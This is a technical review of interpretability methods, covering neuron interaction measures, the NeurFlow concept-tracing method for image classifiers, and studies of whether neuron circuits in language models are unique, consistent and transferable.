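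In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured dependence between heads on the same task. Some heads track where a name is repeated, and later heads use this information. All 36 pairs with one head of each kind had a negative joint effect.

If an earlier neuron matters only because it drives a later one, ablating either breaks the same path, so their joint effect is negative. The two inputs to the minimum also have a negative joint effect, even though neither influences the other. We therefore can't tell from a negative value whether two neurons form a chain or feed into a third neuron that needs both.

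### When the sign misleads

The rule about signs assumes that both neurons help the behaviour. Suppose two neurons harm it together, so that the output is $-\min(a,b)$. Ablating one or both raises the output by 1, so every drop is −1 and the joint effect is −1 + 1 + 1 = +1. The sign is positive even though each neuron depends on the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, where two heads push the model towards the wrong name. Ablating an earlier head halved the harm they did, which gave positive joint effects.

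Negative values can also appear because a measure has a floor. If a classifier has 74% accuracy and ablating either of two neurons lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points, ablating both can't lower it by 100. Logit differences have no such floor, which makes them safer for measuring interactions.

Terminology varies too. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and together. In one model, the joint drop was 1.8 smaller than the sum of the separate drops, and the study calls this redundancy because the losses overlap. But parts that can replace each other would normally produce a joint drop larger than the sum, so a shared path seems at least as likely an explanation. The study also made this measurement only once.

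The size of joint effects depends on what replaces the original activations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a head by patching. The first removes the head's output from a normal run, and the second restores that output in a run on a different input. If the head did not interact with the rest of the model, the two scores would be equal. One of GPT-2's main name heads scored 0.29 by the first method and 2.58 by the second.

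The two methods ranked heads almost identically (correlation 0.996) on subject–verb agreement, where the paired sentences differ by a single word. On the name task, where the second sentence uses a different set of names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a head's interaction with the rest of the model disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and that its maximum size shrinks as the two sets of activations get closer. Adding up separate scores is therefore safest when the paired inputs are very similar.

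### Joint effects of groups

The same formula works for two groups $A$ and $B$:

$$I(A,B)=\Delta(A\cup B)-\Delta(A)-\Delta(B)$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the joint effect of the 26 heads in the name circuit and the other 118 heads in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, which is about 2.5 less than the sum of the two separate drops, so the joint effect was about −2.5.

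The two groups do not simply work in series, because the other heads' effect reverses when the circuit is removed. They help a little while the circuit works, but once it is gone they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them raises the logit difference by about 1.1. By the definition given earlier, the circuit's completeness would be about −0.29, which is below the supposedly perfect score of 0. A single negative number can hide a change in what a group does, so the separate drops are worth checking too.

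Grouping also affects which joint effects an analyst can see. If two neurons that can compensate for each other are in different groups, the groups have a positive joint effect. If they are in the same group, ablating it removes both, and their redundancy no longer appears as an interaction.

### Three or more neurons

Pairs are not always enough. If the output is $\max(a,b,c)$, ablating any two neurons has no effect because the third still works, so every pair has a joint effect of 0. The redundancy appears only when all three are gone. For a set $T$ of any size, the general formula is

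$$I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,\Delta(R)$$

The sum adds the drop for the whole set, subtracts the drops for subsets missing one neuron, adds the drops for subsets missing two, and so on. Adding $I$ over all the subsets of a group, including single neurons, gives the drop from ablating the whole group.

For three neurons, the sign of the three-way term no longer distinguishes redundancy from dependence. With the maximum, the term is 1 − 0 + 0 = +1. With the minimum, every drop is 1, so the term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The two cases differ only in their lower-order terms, which are all 0 for the maximum and, for the minimum, +1 for each neuron and −1 for each pair.

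An alternative is to start with every neuron ablated and restore them. If $V(R)$ is the output when only the neurons in $R$ work, the Harsanyi dividend of a set is

$$H(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,V(R)$$

The minimum of three neurons now has a single nonzero term, a dividend of 1 for the whole set, which is why researchers call the dividend an AND interaction. The maximum has seven nonzero terms: +1 for each neuron, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) also defines an OR interaction, which is the same as $I(T)$. Starting from the intact network therefore gives a simple description of a backup mechanism, but a mechanism that needs all its parts is simpler to describe starting with every neuron removed.

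The Shapley interaction index avoids choosing a starting point by averaging over all of them. For a network of $n$ neurons, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives it as

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S\cup\{j\})+V(S)\Big]$$

The bracket measures the joint effect of $i$ and $j$ when the other working neurons are those in $S$. Its sign is opposite to the ablation formula's, so redundancy is negative here. For the maximum of three neurons, the bracket for $a$ and $b$ is 0 if $c$ works and −1 if it doesn't. The index averages these values to −0.5, so it detects redundancy that pairwise ablation of the intact network missed. However, like Neuron Shapley, it relies on networks with large parts missing.

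The index's scores also don't add up to the output. In this example, each neuron's Shapley value is 1/3 and each of the three pairs scores −1/2, which adds up to −0.5, while the output is 1. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the original 1999 definition dropped the requirement that scores add up to the total. The later Shapley–Taylor index restores it. When limited to pairs, it gives each neuron its own dividend and divides the dividends of larger groups among the pairs. Here each neuron gets 1 and each pair gets −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, which adds up to 1. The same pair of neurons thus scores 0, −1/2 or −2/3 depending on the definition, so an interaction score means little without its definition.

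### Keeping the cost down

A set of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets, and calculating every term exactly requires the output for each one. Six groups have 64 subsets, which are easy to measure. The 23 hand-picked neurons in the Texas circuit have about 8.4 million, and the full 257 have about $10^{77}$. Measuring only pairs takes much less computation, since 257 neurons form 32,896 pairs, but it would miss the backup in the maximum of three.

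*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backups by ablating a set of parts already known to matter and measuring how the effect of every other part changes. In the maximum of three, ablating $a$ and $b$ raises the effect of $c$ from 0 to 1. This change combines all the interactions between $c$ and the ablated set, including the three-way one, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate each separately. The method needs only about two extra runs per candidate, but the analyst has to know beforehand which set to ablate.

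Another hope is that most terms are close to zero. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that a few large interactions can reproduce a network's output on all $2^n$ combinations of present and missing inputs. These interactions are between parts of the input, such as words or the stones on a Go board. The mathematical guarantee behind this result requires, among other conditions, that the output keep falling as more parts go missing. In GPT-2's name task, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating 26 of them, so it would be risky to assume this condition holds for the parts inside a network.

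Several recent methods fit a substitute for the network that takes less computation to run. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) uses a tensor network, a compact formula made of many small connected tables of numbers. The formula is linear in each part separately, so an average over all the subsets reduces to a polynomial in one variable, which a modest number of points determines exactly. For one pair among 257 neurons, this would take 4 × 256 = 1,024 evaluations of the formula instead of $2^{257}$ runs of the network. *TN-SHAP-G* arranges the tables to follow a known graph of connections, which could suit a circuit whose edges an analyst has already traced.

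These methods were mostly developed for input features, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Neuron Shapley already applies the same theory to neurons. The substitute also has to be accurate for heavily ablated versions of the real network, and checking this requires running many of those versions.

For a small circuit, grouping the neurons first may be the simplest option. Ablating every combination of six groups takes 63 runs besides the normal one, and these give the interactions of every order between groups. But the results depend on the grouping and leave out interactions between neurons in the same group.

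## NeurFlow, a method that maps groups of neurons in image classifiers

NeurFlow scores neurons, groups them and measures how the groups interact, all in one automatic procedure. Cao and colleagues presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The user supplies a trained image classifier and a set of images that the network assigns to one class, such as "bee". NeurFlow then produces a tree with the class at the top and the network's layers below it. Each node is a group of neurons, illustrated by image patches that excite them, and each edge has a weight that measures how strongly a lower group influences a higher one. Nobody has to list concepts in advance or label neurons by hand.

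### What a neuron responds to

NeurFlow first cuts every image into patches of three sizes: the whole image, windows half as wide and high, and windows a quarter as wide and high. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so one image gives 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches, and a class gives roughly 2,500 in total. The small patches are meant to capture simple features such as colours and edges, and the large ones whole objects. Cao and colleagues found that neurons in early layers tended to respond most strongly to small patches, and those in later layers to large ones.

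A neuron's concept is the set of $k$ patches that activate it most strongly. The usual setting is $k = 50$, which is about the top 2% of the patches.

All the patches come from images of one class, so the concept describes only what the neuron does for that class. In a tree for a breed of cat, the cat-and-car neuron's concept would probably be 50 cat patches, and the neuron would seem to have a single meaning. This is reasonable for explaining one class, but the neuron may need a different description in another class's tree.

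### Core concept neurons

For each target neuron $a$, NeurFlow looks for the neurons in the layer below that do most to determine its concept. Suppose we ablate a set $S$ of those neurons and find the target's 50 strongest patches again. Cao and colleagues define a loss as the share of the original patches that are still there:

$$L(S,a)=\frac{|V_a^{\overline{S}}\cap V_a|}{|V_a|}$$

Here $V_a$ is the original concept and $V_a^{\overline{S}}$ is the concept after the ablation. If 10 of the 50 patches remain, the loss is 0.2. The core concept neurons of $a$ are the set of at most $\tau$ neurons that gives the lowest loss, so removing this set changes the concept most. Usually $\tau = 16$.

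Finding this set exactly is impossible in practice. The last block of ResNet50, one of the networks tested, outputs 2,048 channels, and there are about $4\times10^{39}$ ways to choose 16 of them. NeurFlow instead scores each neuron with integrated gradients, using the target's activation as the output and zero as the baseline. It sums each neuron's scores over the target's 50 patches and keeps the 16 neurons whose sums have the largest absolute values, so neurons that strongly inhibit the target can be included.

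The shortcut measures something slightly different from the definition. A neuron that adds the same large amount to the target on every patch gets a high score, but removing it lowers the target's activation equally on all of them. As long as the target still fires, the same 50 patches activate it most, so the concept doesn't change. The shortcut also scores neurons separately, so it ignores the joint effects of removing a whole set, which the definition includes.

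The procedure starts at the class's logit and finds its core neurons in the layer below. Each core neuron then becomes a target, and the search repeats down the network. With $\tau = 16$, the second step can produce up to 256 neurons, or fewer if some targets share core neurons.

### From patches to groups of neurons

A neuron's 50 patches may show several different things, so NeurFlow splits them into "semantic groups". It represents each patch by the average activation of each neuron in the layer below, so patches that the network processes similarly are close together. It then groups the patches with agglomerative clustering, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.

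The algorithm compares groupings of two clusters, three clusters and so on, but doesn't include the option of keeping all the patches in one cluster. Every neuron therefore gets at least two semantic groups, even if all its patches show the same thing. This would inflate a count of polysemantic neurons, but the next step can undo an unnecessary split.

In that step, NeurFlow averages the descriptions of the patches in each semantic group and clusters the semantic groups of all the core neurons. Two neurons belong to the same neuron group if they have semantic groups in the same cluster. An invented example for the class "bee" shows how this works.

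| Neuron | Its semantic groups | Neuron groups it joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | petals; leaves | Petals, Leaves |
| B | petals; stripes | Petals, Stripes |
| C | dark leaves; pale leaves | Leaves |

Neurons A and B each join two groups. Neuron C's concept is split unnecessarily, but both halves end up in the same cluster, so C joins only one group. The concept of the "Leaves" group consists of A's leaf patches and all of C's patches.

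### Edge weights

NeurFlow gives a core neuron a separate edge to each of the target's semantic groups, since the neuron may help the target respond to petals and have no effect on its response to leaves. It recalculates the integrated-gradients score using only the patches in that semantic group, then divides by the sum of the absolute scores of all the target's core neurons:

$$w(a,s,V_{a,j})=\frac{T(a,s,V_{a,j})}{\sum_{s'\in S_a}|T(a,s',V_{a,j})|}$$

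$T$ is the score of neuron $s$ on the target's $j$-th semantic group $V_{a,j}$, and $S_a$ is the set of core neurons. If three core neurons have scores of 6, −3 and 1, the absolute values add up to 10, so the edge weights are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1.

The weight between two groups is the sum of the weights between their members, counting only the semantic groups that put each target in the upper group. Suppose the neurons with weights 0.6 and 0.1 form a lower group. Their weights to this target add up to 0.7. If the upper group contains one more target, to which the same two neurons have weights of 0.3 and −0.1, those weights add another 0.2, so the weight between the groups is 0.9.

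A weight shows a neuron's share of the influence on a target, but not how strong that influence is. For example, scores of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.01 would also give weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. Unlike attribution flow, a weight also doesn't show how much the target matters for the final answer. Positive and negative weights can cancel when neurons are grouped. If the neurons with weights 0.6 and −0.3 were in one group, their combined weight would be 0.3, and the diagram wouldn't show that they have opposite effects on the target.

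### Tests on two image classifiers

Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), using photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They used $\tau = 16$, $k = 50$ and $N = 50$ unless they were varying a setting. $N$ is the number of steps in the integrated-gradients calculation.

They first checked whether the core neurons determine a target's concept. For 50 targets, they compared the core set with 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer, using sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. In every layer they tested, ablating the core set changed the concept more, on average, than ablating a random set. A few random sets did better, but only negligibly. They describe the core sets as near-optimal, but with around $10^{39}$ possible sets, 100 random draws are very unlikely to include one of the best. The test shows only that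 the scores are much better than chance.

A more demanding test compares NeurFlow with the simpler rule used in the Distill circuits articles, which is to choose the neurons with the largest connection weights to the target. Over 100 targets, NeurFlow's choice gave a lower loss by an average of 0.082 in ResNet50 and 0.013 in GoogLeNet. For a concept of 50 patches, ablating NeurFlow's neurons displaced about four more patches in ResNet50 and less than one more in GoogLeNet, so the simpler rule was almost as good in GoogLeNet. But that rule works only between layers joined directly by weights, while gradients can also connect layers that are further apart.

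They then tested whether the core neurons matter for the network's answers by ablating either the core neurons or all the other neurons in the chosen layers, using 50 random classes. Ablating core neurons reduced accuracy more than ablating equally many random ones. The difference was largest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, near the end of the network, where ablating core neurons reduced accuracy to almost zero and ablating random ones had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons also preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. Results were less stable with 4 or 8 core neurons per target, and with 20 or 24 the loss of accuracy became negligible.

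To check whether NeurFlow had missed important neurons, they enlarged the sets by 50% with neurons that another method ranked highly. This made almost no difference in ResNet50. In GoogLeNet, it improved accuracy by 25% in the hardest case, where they kept only the selected neurons from the classifier down to layer 5b. They call this a test of completeness, but it is closer to a test of faithfulness.

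The random sets in these experiments are a weak control because they cannot distinguish neurons with specific content from neurons that are important in general, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) points out.

#### Do the scores predict the effect of ablation?

The edge weights have no known correct values to compare against, so Cao and colleagues tested whether the scores they are based on predict how much a concept changes when neurons are ablated. For each of ten targets, they ablated 500 random sets of 1 to 50 neurons and compared the change with the sum of the neurons' absolute scores. For single neurons, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. It fell as the sets grew, which would be expected if neurons have joint effects that aren't reflected in their individual scores.

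Integrated gradients also had a higher average correlation than most of the alternatives, including LRP and a statistical technique called knockoffs. Gradient SHAP did about as well but took longer.

These results support the ranking of individual neurons, but they are weaker evidence for the edges between groups. The test added absolute scores, while NeurFlow adds positive and negative weights, which can cancel. A separate experiment compared adding weights with averaging them, using random groups of 1 to 50 neurons. This range favours adding, since ablating 50 neurons will usually change more than ablating one. Both experiments used single neurons as targets. A more direct test would be to ablate one of NeurFlow's own groups and check whether the groups above it change by the amounts the edges predict.

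The choice of $k$ seems to matter little for finding core neurons. When Cao and colleagues varied $k$ from 30 to 190, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average. This does not show whether the semantic groups also stayed the same.

#### Agreement with NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT

Two older methods, NeuronMCT (Khakzar and colleagues, 2021) and NeuCEPT (Vu and colleagues, 2022), look for neurons that are critical to the network's output. Cao and colleagues ran NeurFlow and these two methods on ten random classes, selected the same number of neurons with each, and measured the overlap with the F1 score. For sets of equal size, F1 is the share of neurons they have in common.

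| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |

NeurFlow scores most neurons, those below the top of the tree, by their effect on targets in the next layer up rather than on the output. Its agreement with NeuronMCT is encouraging because working down one layer at a time still leads to many of the neurons that a method aimed at the output would choose.

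Agreement doesn't show that either method is right, though. Different sets of neurons may also produce the same behaviour, as in the language models that Eswar and colleagues studied, so NeuCEPT's lower overlap doesn't show that it is wrong. Cao and colleagues' ablation results are better evidence, but they cover only three classes. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", ablating NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the prediction, while ablating NeurFlow's groups, which contained fewer neurons, changed it substantially. For "bee", both methods found groups whose ablation could change the prediction.

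### Why the network saw bees that weren't there

The most concrete use of NeurFlow so far is finding out why ResNet50 labels some pictures "bee" when they contain no bee. Kim and colleagues (2024) had generated captions for the images that the network assigned to each class, looked for common keywords, and concluded that flower petals biased the network towards "bee". But their evidence was a correlation, and bees often sit on flowers, so petals would be common in these pictures even if the network ignored them.

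Cao and colleagues needed a way to tell whether a group of neurons is responding to a picture. They divide each neuron's activation by its highest activation on any patch, then take the geometric mean over the group:

$$M(v,G)=\Bigg(\prod_{s\in G}\frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max \phi_s}\Bigg)^{1/|G|}$$

where $\phi_s(v)$ is the activation of neuron $s$ on patch $v$. Three neurons at 90%, 80% and 70% of their maximum give a score of 0.80. If the third is at only 1%, the score falls to 0.19, even though the other two still fire strongly. The group therefore scores highly only when its neurons agree, which helps when each one has several meanings. The drawback is that a single unusual neuron can spoil the score, so in practice they use only the five neurons closest to the group's centre.

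In the last block of ResNet50, the "bee" tree had only three groups, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the false positives had high scores for petals and green backgrounds. Ablating the neurons in these groups changed the probabilities drastically, and the network no longer predicted "bee". Ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. The green background was a new finding, since the keyword study had not mentioned it.

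This improves on counting keywords because it measures the effect of changing the network. But NeurFlow selects core neurons for their influence on the class, so ablating almost any group of them would probably affect "bee" more than ablating random neurons would. The groups may also overlap, so removing the "petals" group could remove part of the "bee" group.

Cao and colleagues also checked which images lost most of their "bee" logit when they ablated each group. These images had petals for the petals group and green backgrounds for the background group. This result is more convincing because general damage to the network would not explain why different groups affect different images.

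The most direct test would be to paint over the petals and see whether the network still classifies the image as a bee. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use similar edits to find circuits in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They cut the main object out of a photograph and fill the gap with a plausible background, so that the two versions differ mainly in whether the object is there. Such pairs are the visual counterpart of text pairs like "The parents" and "The parent".

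In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon uses a different method to trace a similar mistake, in which ResNet50 classified a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a football. Zeroing neurons in a circuit that responds to football-like patterns raised the logit for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations of a circuit for the dog's features. Raising the logit for the right answer is more informative than disrupting a wrong one, since there are many ways to disrupt an answer, but this result comes from a single example.

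### Automatic labels

A group's concept is a set of patches, so Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model that accepts both images and text, to describe what the patches have in common. They prompted it to write one or two sentences about shared visual features, ignore outliers, and avoid subjective words such as "scary".

A second prompt shows the model the patches for one group and for the groups in the layer below with the largest edge weights to it. The model lists the features of each lower group, matches them to features of the higher group, and describes how they might combine, as when curves of several orientations form a circle. It may also report no match. Repeating this layer by layer gives a written account of how the network builds up a class. In their example, "great white shark", they judged that the model identified and matched the features correctly.

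NeurFlow does not score its labels, so it is hard to know how often they are right. The instruction to ignore outliers could also make a mixed group look more uniform than it is. The descriptions of how features combine are even less certain. The edge weights determine which groups the model is shown, but the model works only from how the patches look. It could produce a plausible explanation relating curves to circles even if the network used the curve neurons for something else. ADAG checks its descriptions against the neurons' scores, but even its labels can mislead.

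### The choice of images

No one seems to have published an extension or detailed criticism of NeurFlow by late 2026. But other research on image classifiers suggests that its results could depend on which images the user supplies.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of choosing the highest-scoring channels for a class. To find which choices were stable, they repeated the selection on 1,000 random subsets of the images, leaving out each image with a probability of 60%. They kept a channel only if there was strong evidence that it would be selected more than 95% of the time. In ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet50, the stable channels reached 95% accuracy on images of the chosen class using 34% of the channels, while the ordinary method reached at best 83%, using 70% of them. In the circuit for digital watches, many of the unstable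 channels responded to hands and wrists.

NeurFlow also keeps the highest-scoring neurons on images of one class, so its core neurons may be unstable in the same way. Anani and colleagues designed their procedure to work with any selection method, so someone could apply it to NeurFlow. With caching, it takes about 2.4 times the usual running time. But discarding the unstable neurons might make it harder to find a classifier's mistakes. Petals often appear in pictures of bees, much as wrists appear in pictures of watches, so the procedure could discard neurons that respond to petals, which Cao and colleagues wanted to find.

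The same study gives a reason to be cautious about tests that keep only the selected neurons. On ImageNet-A, a collection of hard-to-classify photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time, while the stable circuits reached 94%. Removing most of a network is unlikely to make it that much better at recognising objects. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so removing the evidence for other classes probably made the right answer easier to reach. High accuracy in such a test therefore doesn't show that a circuit can tell its class apart from others.

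### Strong activations and other architectures

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a concept is based on only the strongest activations, and that other researchers include a wider range. If a neuron responds strongly to petals and moderately to yellow cloth, the cloth may never appear among the neuron's top 50 patches. How much this matters depends on how the network uses moderate activations. Tigges and colleagues' results would support looking at the top patches, but those results come from a language model and may not hold for image classifiers.

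Even a neuron's strongest activations do not always point to one clear concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which also clusters the patches that excite a neuron most, found that for some neurons these patches show no consistent pattern. NeurFlow has no step for excluding such neurons, so it would still divide their patches into semantic groups, and a labelling model told to look for common features might well name those groups. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared the images that activate a neuron most with images that three generation methods produced for the same neuron, and got mixed or texture-like results. It interprets this as a sign of superposition, though Cammarata would probably attribute at least some of it to the generation methods.

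Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow mainly on two convolutional networks. They suggest that it could work on other designs if the user first defines what counts as a neuron, but they leave this for future work. Kwon has applied a related method to vision transformers. It zeroes one neuron at a time and connects it to neurons in the next layer whose activations fall, provided that many of the images that most strongly activate one neuron also do so for the other. Żukowska and colleagues also studied vision transformers, but traced connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of neurons.

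A version for language models would need larger changes. Text has no obvious equivalent of a patch, and a list of a gated neuron's highest activations would leave out its large negative ones.

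## Testing whether a group of neurons explains a behaviour

In a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons has little effect. This shows that the group matters for that answer, but separate tests are needed to show that the model needs all 18 neurons, that no other neurons could have the same effect, that the neurons carry information about the film, or that they play the same part in other questions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, the result holds for that kind of ablation on the prompts tested and doesn't single out one circuit as the mechanism.

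Ömer Tekin Yavuz tested the claims separately in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model and intervened on all 4,096 subsets of them, changing activations only at the prompt's last token. Yavuz measured the answer margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen alternative.

### A constant signal that looks like knowledge

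In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz searched two layers for the 12 neurons that most lowered the margin between the options when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 together lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it almost unchanged. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing them together. Zeroing the same group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

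These results don't show that the group stores knowledge about capitals. When Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with the values the same neurons took on other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less.

The replacement did so little because the activations hardly vary between questions. A typical neuron in the group had an activation of about 2.5, only about 0.12 away from its average on the other questions. The group therefore matters under zero ablation but not under resampling, like the always-active neuron in the earlier comparison of baselines. The model depends on the group's signal, but a signal that is the same for every question can't determine which capital the model chooses. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options, which would be surprising if it stored a fact about Paris.

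Resampling can also miss information that the neurons carry. Every replacement came from another two-option question about capitals, so the neurons could still carry something that all these questions share, such as the format. Testing that would require replacements from a different kind of question.

### Steering the answer to an intermediate step

The second study used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains. The three models tested knew nearly all the separate facts but combined them correctly in only about half the chains, which left 10 or 11 usable chains per model. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer.

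For each chain, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied their activations from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. The model's answer then began with the intermediate entity, such as "Simba", in 9 of 11 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer.

It is less clear what information the neurons carry. Patching typically raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7, so it did more than suppress the right answer. But patching the same neurons with activations from a different chain also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model. Part of the effect therefore comes from losing the original activations and doesn't depend on the new ones carrying information about Simba.

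The patch comes from the end of the first-step question, where the model is about to output "Simba", so the copied neurons might also just promote that word without being part of how the model works out who killed Simba's father. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component affects an answer without showing what the component computes.

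### How many of the 12 neurons are needed

Yavuz then looked for the smallest "sufficient" subset, where a subset is sufficient if patching it alone makes the model prefer the intermediate answer. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the rest of the model keeps working.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
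| Chains with two sufficient subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Fit of an additive model ($R^2$) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of the additive model | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Drop in margin on the group's own chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Drop in margin on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

It rarely took all 12 changes to alter the model's answer. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many chains, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

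Whether such alternatives exist depends partly on how confident the model was initially. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains two sets of five that don't overlap. If the margin starts at 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The group would seem to have an indispensable core only in the second case, even though the neurons are the same in both.

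The results fit this pattern. Thirteen of the 15 chains with a margin below 4 had separate sufficient subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 chains with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen results, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

The slopes in the table mean that a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a clear joint effect. This doesn't show that neurons in general act independently, because Yavuz selected neurons largely for their individual effects, and that method would miss neurons that compensate for each other. Rounding errors of up to half a logit could also hide small interactions.

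The groups worked almost equally well on reworded versions of the same question but had little effect on other chains. This weak transfer supports the claim that the neurons carry something specific to the Lion King question and counts against the claim that they perform two-step reasoning in general. In the capitals study, strong transfer was a hint that the neurons had nothing to do with any particular capital.

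These are pilot-scale results. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, no model contributed more than 11 chains, and each question had only one random group for comparison. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their margins and didn't check what the models would write.

### Neuron groups change from example to example

Yavuz selected a new group for every chain, but researchers often want one group for a whole task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether this is realistic with five models and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. They scored all the neurons on each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the neurons that scored in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. They did the same with attention heads and whole MLP blocks.

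Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated with the average drop when the other tasks' circuits are ablated. The table gives the results for two scoring methods, integrated gradients and RelP.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
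|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |

Neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied across its examples, whereas circuits of larger components were consistent across examples but not specific to one task. Component size explains much of this difference, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks.

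A consistency of 4% amounts to roughly 1,000 neurons, because the top 10% contains at least 23,000. If each example's neurons were selected at random, almost none would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Chance therefore doesn't explain why these neurons recur, but they describe only a small part of what happens on any one example. This may be unavoidable for the science questions, since each concerns different facts.

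In one exception to the specificity result, ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task didn't reduce accuracy on that task. In GPT-2, attention heads do most of the computation for this task, and the same may be true of the newer models.

Of the neurons that either scoring method included in a task's circuit, only about 16% were in both methods' circuits, so anyone who names "the neurons for addition" should say which method found them. The overall pattern held for both methods and when Li and Subramani replaced zero ablation with mean ablation, so constant signals like the one in the capitals study don't fully explain it.

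SAE features don't seem to solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

### More than one circuit can do the task

When two methods choose different neurons, one of them may be wrong, or the network may contain several circuits that each do the task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

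Networks can produce identical outputs using different algorithms. For example, XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One network could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found, on average, about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and, by swapping activations between inputs, searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

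These counts probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by an unnecessary connection. But widening the layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more than four things, so we can't infer from these toy networks how many explanations to expect in a language model.

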